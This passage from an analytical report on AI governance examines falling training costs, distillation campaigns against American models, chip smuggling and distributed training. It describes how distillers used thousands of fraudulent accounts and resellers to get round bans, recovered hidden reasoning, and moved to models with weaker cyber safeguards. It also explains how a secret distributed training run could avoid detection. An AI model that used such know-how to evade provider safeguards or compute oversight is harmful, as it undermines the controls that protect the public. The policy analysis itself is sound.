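| 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | about 120 | $1 million |
| 10^22 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1 or 2 | $10,000 |

Cheaper chips would lower these costs further. If operations per dollar keep doubling every two years, the $1 million run would cost about $250,000 by the time the threefold rate made it possible.

A government also needs to know how many developers could pay the prices in the table. Arnold's count of at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models is a reasonable starting figure for those that could spend $105 million on one run, although many large companies outside the field could also afford it. For lower prices, a rough pattern in economics may help. The number of companies above a given size tends to be inversely proportional to that size. If AI budgets follow the same pattern,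 a hundredfold drop in price would raise the number of possible developers from 12 to 1,200. The increase would be only to 120 if budgets are more concentrated, so that the number grows with the square root of the drop in price.

Even 120 projects would be far too many for coercion that might work against three. A government with an independent 95% chance of stopping each project would have a 0.2% chance of stopping them all. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one.

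Most organisations that could afford to build a dangerous model will never try, and some that try will fail. Training at the largest scale is a hard engineering problem, and Pilz and colleagues warn that money for chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model. But much of the difficulty comes from making thousands of chips work together, and a run on 120 chips would largely avoid that problem.

The bottom row is the least reliable. Training GPT-3 took more than 10^22 operations in 2020, and nobody knows whether a smaller run could ever produce all the abilities of a 2026 frontier model. Scher's data cover only two and a half years, much too short a period to support a forecast of a 10,000-fold decline.

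The starting level is also uncertain, but it affects the wait less than the rate does. If danger begins at 10^28 operations instead of 10^26, the wait until a run of 10^24 is enough doubles, from 4.2 to 8.4 years at the threefold rate or from 1.1 to 2.2 years at the 60-fold rate. Using the threefold rate instead of the 60-fold rate makes the wait almost four times as long.

### Whether newcomers get the full saving

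The table assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this. Ho and colleagues' historical estimate implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to measure how much compute each had saved. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Even with innovations that other researchers had measured, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

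Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The team trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an undemanding level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

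Efficiency gains that depend on scale weaken any forecast that applies a large company's gains to a much smaller developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how such gains might arise. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. Had it tried the new methods at the old scale, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. The difference is small, but a developer working at a hundredth of the scale might lose much more of the benefit.

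This is a weaker objection to Scher's estimate, because Scher looked at models that followers had actually trained, with whatever savings were available at their scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also used networks of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than current models, so their results for large runs depend on a long extrapolation. Still, a follower who moves from 10^26 operations down to 10^24 and then 10^22 may find each further reduction harder.

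Secrecy about training methods may matter more. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. Anthropic's McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a developer that already has Anthropic's methods needs 10^26 operations, and a newcomer relying on public research would need more.

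The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A $105 million training run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, but Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

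The first company to develop a capability pays for the ideas that fail as well as those that work. Suppose it spends $1 billion on experiments and then $100 million on the final training run. A follower who knew exactly what the company had learned could match its model for a little over $100 million, while one who knew nothing might have to spend $1.1 billion. Most followers will spend something in between, and those who can train on a stronger model's outputs may skip part of the work. High research spending therefore does more to keep a leader at the frontier than to stop others from copying any particular capability.

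### Whether the dangerous level stays fixed

The access effect closes the window only if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, rather than only when they are close to the best in the world.

Suppose for simplicity that everyone has the current algorithms, whose efficiency is *G*. A developer who can afford *b* operations then has effective compute *bG*. If developers become dangerous at a fixed level of effective compute, *D*, they need *D*/*G* operations, which falls as algorithms improve. If they instead become dangerous at some fraction *q* of the leader's effective compute, *LG*, where *L* is the number of operations the leader can afford, the condition is *bG* ≥ *qLG*. *G* cancels out, so a developer needs *b* ≥ *qL* however good the algorithms become.

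Suppose a rival needs a fraction *q* of the leader's training compute to be dangerous. If *q* is a tenth and the leader uses 10^26 operations, the rival needs 10^25. If the leader then triples the size of its runs, the rival needs 3 × 10^25. On this view, falling costs don't add any dangerous developers, and rising investment by the leader may remove some.

Biological weapons fit the fixed version better. A pathogen stays dangerous even after a richer company trains a better model, and Pilz and colleagues caution that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous tools may never have needed frontier resources. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. There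 was never a period when only a few developers could afford to train a model of that size.

The level of capability needed to carry out AI research also seems to be fixed. A model that can design a catastrophically dangerous successor doesn't lose that ability when better models appear, although its owner would still need enough chips to build the successor.

The skill needed for a successful cyberattack tends to rise as the best models improve, because a company with the best model can find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models find them. Tucker and colleagues argue that wider access to a technology strengthens defenders as well as attackers, so the result depends on which side improves faster and on whether people install the defences. A hospital that never updates its computers remains vulnerable to attackers with the same level of skill, however good the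 best models become.

The military fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends even more on relative position, because a state that reached superintelligence three years after its rival would face an opponent already far ahead. If this is the danger, the relevant targets are the few leading projects, and they could remain few for as long as frontier training keeps getting more expensive. They would not be easy to attack, however, since they would probably be the best-protected projects in the most powerful countries.

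If governments coerced the leading developers into stopping just short of superintelligence, the threshold for catching up with them would stop moving. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would keep bringing other developers up to that threshold, and any of them might then build superintelligence. A policy that began with three targets could therefore end with a hundred.

Commenters on backslashN's post disagree about how soon this would happen. Plan A, the proposal discussed there, would make all algorithmic advances public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. One commenter argued that Anthropic's disclosure makes covert projects easier than the plan assumed, and so would shorten a pause. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and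 that newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, so a secret developer would still need 10^26 to match it.

If inspectors could reliably detect any run above 10^24 operations, by the same arithmetic a secret project of that kind would become possible after 1.1 to 4.2 years. Those rates come from years when the leading companies were racing, publishing some of their methods and releasing ever stronger models for others to learn from. A halt that also stopped their research would probably slow the decline in training costs, but limiting only the size of training runs would leave their researchers free to keep lowering those costs.

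## How distillation helps followers catch up

Distillation means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). It can save a follower both research and training compute, and a company that sells access to its best model has trouble preventing it.

### From the teacher's answers to a working student

The follower starts with a pretrained model, either its own or an open-weight one, to serve as the student. It collects questions and tasks in the area it wants to improve and sends them to the teacher through the same paid service that ordinary customers use. It saves the answers, along with as much of the teacher's written-out reasoning as it can get, and throws out the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict the saved text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

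Distillation can use small amounts of data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

After imitation, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, 64 attempts have a 0.6% chance of producing even one success to learn from. If copying the teacher's solutions first raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%.

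"Distillation" originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives every possible next token, which requires access to those probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training minimises −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), summed over the whole vocabulary. A follower who has only the teacher's text knows which token *x* the teacher produced, and minimises −log *q*(*x*). Averaged over enough answers, the two losses converge, but the follower may need a great many answers to learn what it could have learned from the probabilities at once.

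Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't reveal enough for developers to use the original method. Developers can still use the full method on their own company's models or on open models with a permissive licence. They can train on the teacher's probabilities or its internal activity, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

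Stealing a model's weights gives the thief an exact copy that is ready to run. A distiller gets only an imitation and still needs a base model, chips for training and people who know how to do it, which gives a government something to find and stop. But a distiller can get access to the model by posing as a customer, without having to break into a well-guarded company.

### The campaigns of 2026

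In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aimed mostly at coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

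OpenAI made similar accusations that month. In a memo to American lawmakers, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their access, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google published evidence of attempts to distill its Gemini models.

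By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five, over periods of different lengths.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
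| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

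These counts come from the accuser, and they overstate the amount of training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When American officials raised the matter in July, AsiaOne reports, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

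### How much computing power it saves

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference.

The best public test of what a student retains comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. The second column gives the number of parameters each model uses to produce a token.

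| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still does well on MATH, but on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The MATH results alone would suggest that distillation reduces the pretraining compute a follower needs by a factor of a hundred or more, while the GPQA results suggest a factor of several. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

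Evidence from wider sets of tests is limited. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they imitate. Human judges preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models are worse at recalling facts. From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

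If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to match a given model by a factor of *s*, and algorithmic progress cuts it by a factor of *r* every year, then distillation lets the follower do so log *s* / log *r* years sooner. With a fivefold saving and sixfold annual progress, that is about 11 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match the model in under five months instead of 15, and one with a hundredth of the compute would need 20 months instead of 31.

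These figures somewhat overstate how much distillation helps followers. The leader has to release its model before anyone can distil it, and the new training run may take several months. The arithmetic also assumes that a small developer can learn as much from the teacher model as a large one can, which the GPQA column gives reason to doubt.

In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because the student model had picked up general reasoning ability. The student did not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and published no figures for this finding, but the finding fits the view of Lambert and others that distillation gives a student a general start in reasoning.

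### Whether followers depend on it

American officials tend to regard distillation as decisive. The NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and call distillation the core of those companies' AI development strategy. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either teacher model.

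They also state that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have affected K3. More broadly, he argued in August 2026 that distillation matters less than it used to. It is most useful for giving a model its first examples in an unfamiliar field, after which the developer still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning. As developers have put more into reinforcement learning, the share of final performance that comes from copied examples has fallen.

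Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open research teams have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller teacher sometimes works better. Good prompts and good environments for the student to practise in are now often harder to get than good answers.

Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, argues that cutting Chinese developers off from distillation would not hamper them much. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese companies could do the same, though it would cost more than distilling. They could also have a model generate many solutions and train it on the correct ones. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without any examples to imitate, though the result was less efficient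 and a little odd.

By November there was some evidence that tightening access had slowed followers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that someone familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

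So Millidge seems too dismissive, at least about the short term. But a delay doesn't show that followers depend on distillation. That same month Zhipu released GLM-5.4, and said a new design let its 750 billion parameters match models three or four times the size. Moonshot found other teacher models, as the title of Constantin's article suggests. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

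### Making a model harder to copy

A company can try to spoil its model's outputs as training data while keeping them useful to customers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 10,000 prompts. Jiang altered the answers in different ways, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each version, and tested each student on mathematics, programming and conversation.

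Almost none of the defences worked. The student trained on unaltered answers scored 67.8% in mathematics, compared with 69.4% after heavy paraphrasing and 66.6% when Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones. Only removing the teacher's reasoning made a large difference, cutting the student's score to 31.4%, but it did not protect the teacher's programming ability from being copied. It also reduced the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which customers would be unlikely to accept.

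Jiang used small models from one family, which may have made copying easier. But the simulated attacker was naive and did not check the answers for mistakes. Customers may lose less in practice, because a company can let its model reason in private and show them a summary. Anthropic does this with Claude. Several developers found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has been closing those gaps since.

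Jiang left other approaches for later work. One changes how the teacher chooses among likely tokens, so that its answers stay correct but are harder to learn from. Watermarking leaves a statistical pattern in the text, which may later make it possible to detect that a student learned from it, but watermarking doesn't prevent the copying. The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. That would spare honest customers, but Jiang's results suggest the alterations would have to be severe to work.

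Companies can also try to keep distillers out. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, requires some users to prove their identity, and tries to trace each network of accounts to the company behind it so that it can ban them all together. It also gave Fable, its most capable widely available model, stronger cyber safeguards. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Moonshot likewise turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. One company's defences therefore achieve little while a rival sells a comparable model with weaker defences.

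Withholding a model seems to work better against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. But a company that withholds its best model gives up much of the income that pays for the next one. Lambert doubted in February that any leading developer would stop selling access for long.

### Laws and sanctions

In April 2026, the White House promised to act against distillation by sharing information with companies, helping develop good defensive practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026) was unimpressed, noting in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the government had committed only to exploring measures. Anthropic says people affiliated with Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

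Uren's main point is that distillation draws on a much larger grey market for American models. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want these models, and resellers sell access at 70% to 90% below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. When a company demands identification, some agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person. The export controls on Fable and Mythos that the American government lifted at the end of June would probably have stopped distillation of those models, but only by stopping almost everyone from using them.

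Punishing the developers directly is more promising, but the American government has been reluctant to do so. In June it dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. By mid-October the government had still not listed anyone for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

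Just Security published a proposal to go much further by first listing the developers, then sanctioning the individuals and resellers involved, and finally barring the developers from any business with American firms. The proposal acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and that blacklisted companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, yet it was distilling Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026.

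A new American rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, may do more, because it limits the chips a follower needs to use what it has copied. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists distillation as one of China's ways of overcoming chip controls. But a follower still has to train the student model, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

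### Who can use it, and for how long a leader can prevent it

Anthropic and the American agencies together name eight Chinese companies as distillers. All eight were already training large models of their own, so none is an example of distillation bringing a small group to the frontier. Preempting eight companies would still be difficult, because even with an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 66%. Without distillation, some of the eight might have remained too far behind to matter.

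Distilling a closed model can also reveal what a follower is working on, because the follower has to keep sending questions to a company that can study them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could tell which skills MiniMax was trying to copy. An intelligence agency could learn a good deal about a foreign project in the same way.

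A leader can observe its followers this way, and slow them somewhat, only while its own model is a much better teacher than any they can download. When a follower runs the teacher on its own chips, nobody can ban its account or limit its queries. The follower can also use the original, more informative form of distillation, because it can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Lambert suspects that open-weight models may already be easier to distil from than closed ones. If an open-weight model reached a dangerous capability level, even perfect defences at OpenAI and Anthropic would not keep that capability from anyone able to train a student model.

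## Untracked chips and training spread over many sites

Falling training costs allow more groups to build a dangerous model, but cheap projects are not necessarily hard to find. A start-up that trains on 120 rented chips may operate openly, while a state could spend billions on a project that nobody abroad knows about. A government's ability to find a project depends on whether anyone tracks its chips and whether training requires them all to be in one place.

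### How chips leave view

Researchers have measured smuggling better than any other route. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

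American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of machines, but much of the resale trade is in small lots. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, reports that the chips also reach China through universities and via Southeast Asia.

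Chips can also go untracked without anyone breaking the law. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how Nvidia's products pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might also stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to let inspectors count those on military sites. Court cases and interviews with dealers would reveal little about such stocks.

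Rented chips stay in a known place, but the customer may be on another continent. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

A chip that one government hasn't tracked may also be known to another. A server missing from American records could be in an ordinary Chinese data centre that the Chinese authorities know about. That would hamper an American sabotage campaign, but not necessarily an agreement under which China policed its own companies.

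### Why a small missing share can be enough

Barnett points out that having most of the world's AI computing power in large, known data centres may not help if the absolute number of untracked chips is large enough for a dangerous training run.

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a three-month training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A government that had tracked 99% of that stock would have missed 220,000, enough for almost seven such runs at once. It would have had to track more than 99.85% to leave too few for one run, and the required percentage rises as the world's stock grows.

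Scattered chips are much less useful than the same number in one building, at least for ordinary training. Somebody would have to gather them, and a site with 32,000 H100s uses enough electricity to attract attention. Newer training methods reduce the need to gather them.

### How separate sites can train one model

Developers usually train on many chips by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated so that the copies stay identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model. A model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each is 144 gigabytes, which takes about three seconds to send over a fast data-centre link and more than three hours over a 100-megabit internet connection. At the slower speed, the exchanges for 30,000 steps would take about eleven years.

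DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023 to avoid most of these exchanges. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone for *H* steps. Site *m* ends with slightly different weights, θ_m, and sends back the difference, θ − θ_m. A coordinator averages the differences from all *M* sites,

Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θ − θ_m),

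and uses Δ to update the shared weights, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. All the sites then start again from the result.

Because the sites communicate only once every *H* steps, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that methods of this kind often let sites synchronise up to 500 times less intensively. The developers of one recent model also compressed each exchange 146-fold with little loss of quality. That much compression would cut the 144 gigabytes to about one, which would take 80 seconds to send over the slow connection.

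In the original method, every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each site keep training while a central program merges whatever results have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, chips divided into eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. The method was designed to cope with faulty hardware, but it could also keep a training run going after a raid on one site.

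These methods waste some computing power because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the loss from infrequent merging at 2% to 10%, but the loss from averaging very many copies can reach 85%. Small sites also have little memory, so their operator must either split the model between sites, which creates more traffic, or train a smaller model on more data than is ideal.

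### The largest runs so far

The biggest companies already train across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Companies usually do this because one location may not be able to supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run using 10 gigawatts across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. An attacker would have about a dozen targets instead of one, but each would be about as easy to see as a large power station.

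Runs that pool computers from many contributors over ordinary internet connections are much smaller. By 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes the largest published DiLoCo-based run, which produced a model of 72 billion parameters. By Rahman's account, the run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations and the model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 200 times as large. Google's decoupled method has matched ordinary training only up to 9 billion parameters.

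The Covenant run was hardly secret, since anyone could join, but projects like it are still difficult to stop. If volunteers in many countries can come and go while training continues, a government may know exactly what is happening but have nobody it can order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, though some developers were aiming for that.

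### How many small sites a secret run would need

Rahman considers a developer with one owner and a reason to hide. Each site is limited to a 100-megabit connection and the computing power of 16 H100s, the most that a treaty proposed by MIRI researchers would leave unregistered. The run may last about two years.

The cheapest solution for 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, is 34 sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each. The 544 chips have a combined peak speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 740 days. Splitting the work is inefficient, which reduces the effective total to 37% of that, or 10^25 operations.

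The last column of the table also accounts for the models being too small for the amount of data. It gives the size of a well-proportioned run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

| Operations | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
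| 10^26 | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations multiplies the cost by more than 120 but increases the equivalent run only about threefold. The last row is also the most doubtful, because Rahman's model relies on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters.

A two-year run makes sense only if the rest of the field has slowed down. Rahman calculates that, at the current pace of progress, any run longer than about four and a half months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and methods. Completing 10^25 operations in that time would take at least five times as many sites as a two-year run.

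Adding sites to one project has a different effect from adding projects, because a government may need to notice only one site to discover the whole project. Rahman expects that an inspection of a single site could expose the rest. If each site had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the government would have a 4% chance of finding at least one of two sites and a 50% chance of finding at least one of 34, and it would be almost certain to find at least one of 4,706.

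### Tracking chips and limiting small clusters

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a message signed with its own key. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and fairly cheap, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Rahman adds that many chips already in use cannot be checked this way, and that this gap will last until those chips wear out.

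On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require GPU rental companies outside the United States to use its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers about 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). At best, it can locate a GPU to within about 20 miles, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

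Congress may go further by requiring that advanced AI chips remain traceable after export. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to ensure this through either location tracking or inventory checks. As of 4 December, the act was due to be added to the annual defence bill but was not yet law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking potentially infeasible, but a congressman who cosponsored the act says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

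The bill allows weaker methods. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals, according to the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing whether the chips work, or asking owners at short notice to send back a random few.

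Rahman also proposes a limit on memory. The treaty MIRI researchers proposed would exempt clusters based on speed alone, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small site could hold a large model. Capping unregistered clusters at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to reach the same quality. But the cap would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by only about half, and no such treaty is in force. Rahman therefore also relies on informants, because every additional site needs people to install and maintain it.

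New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make advanced chips without such factories, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Keeping production concentrated limits how many more chips go missing but doesn't recover the ones already missing.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

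The American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to restrict access to chips through rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or several other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between connected buildings. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

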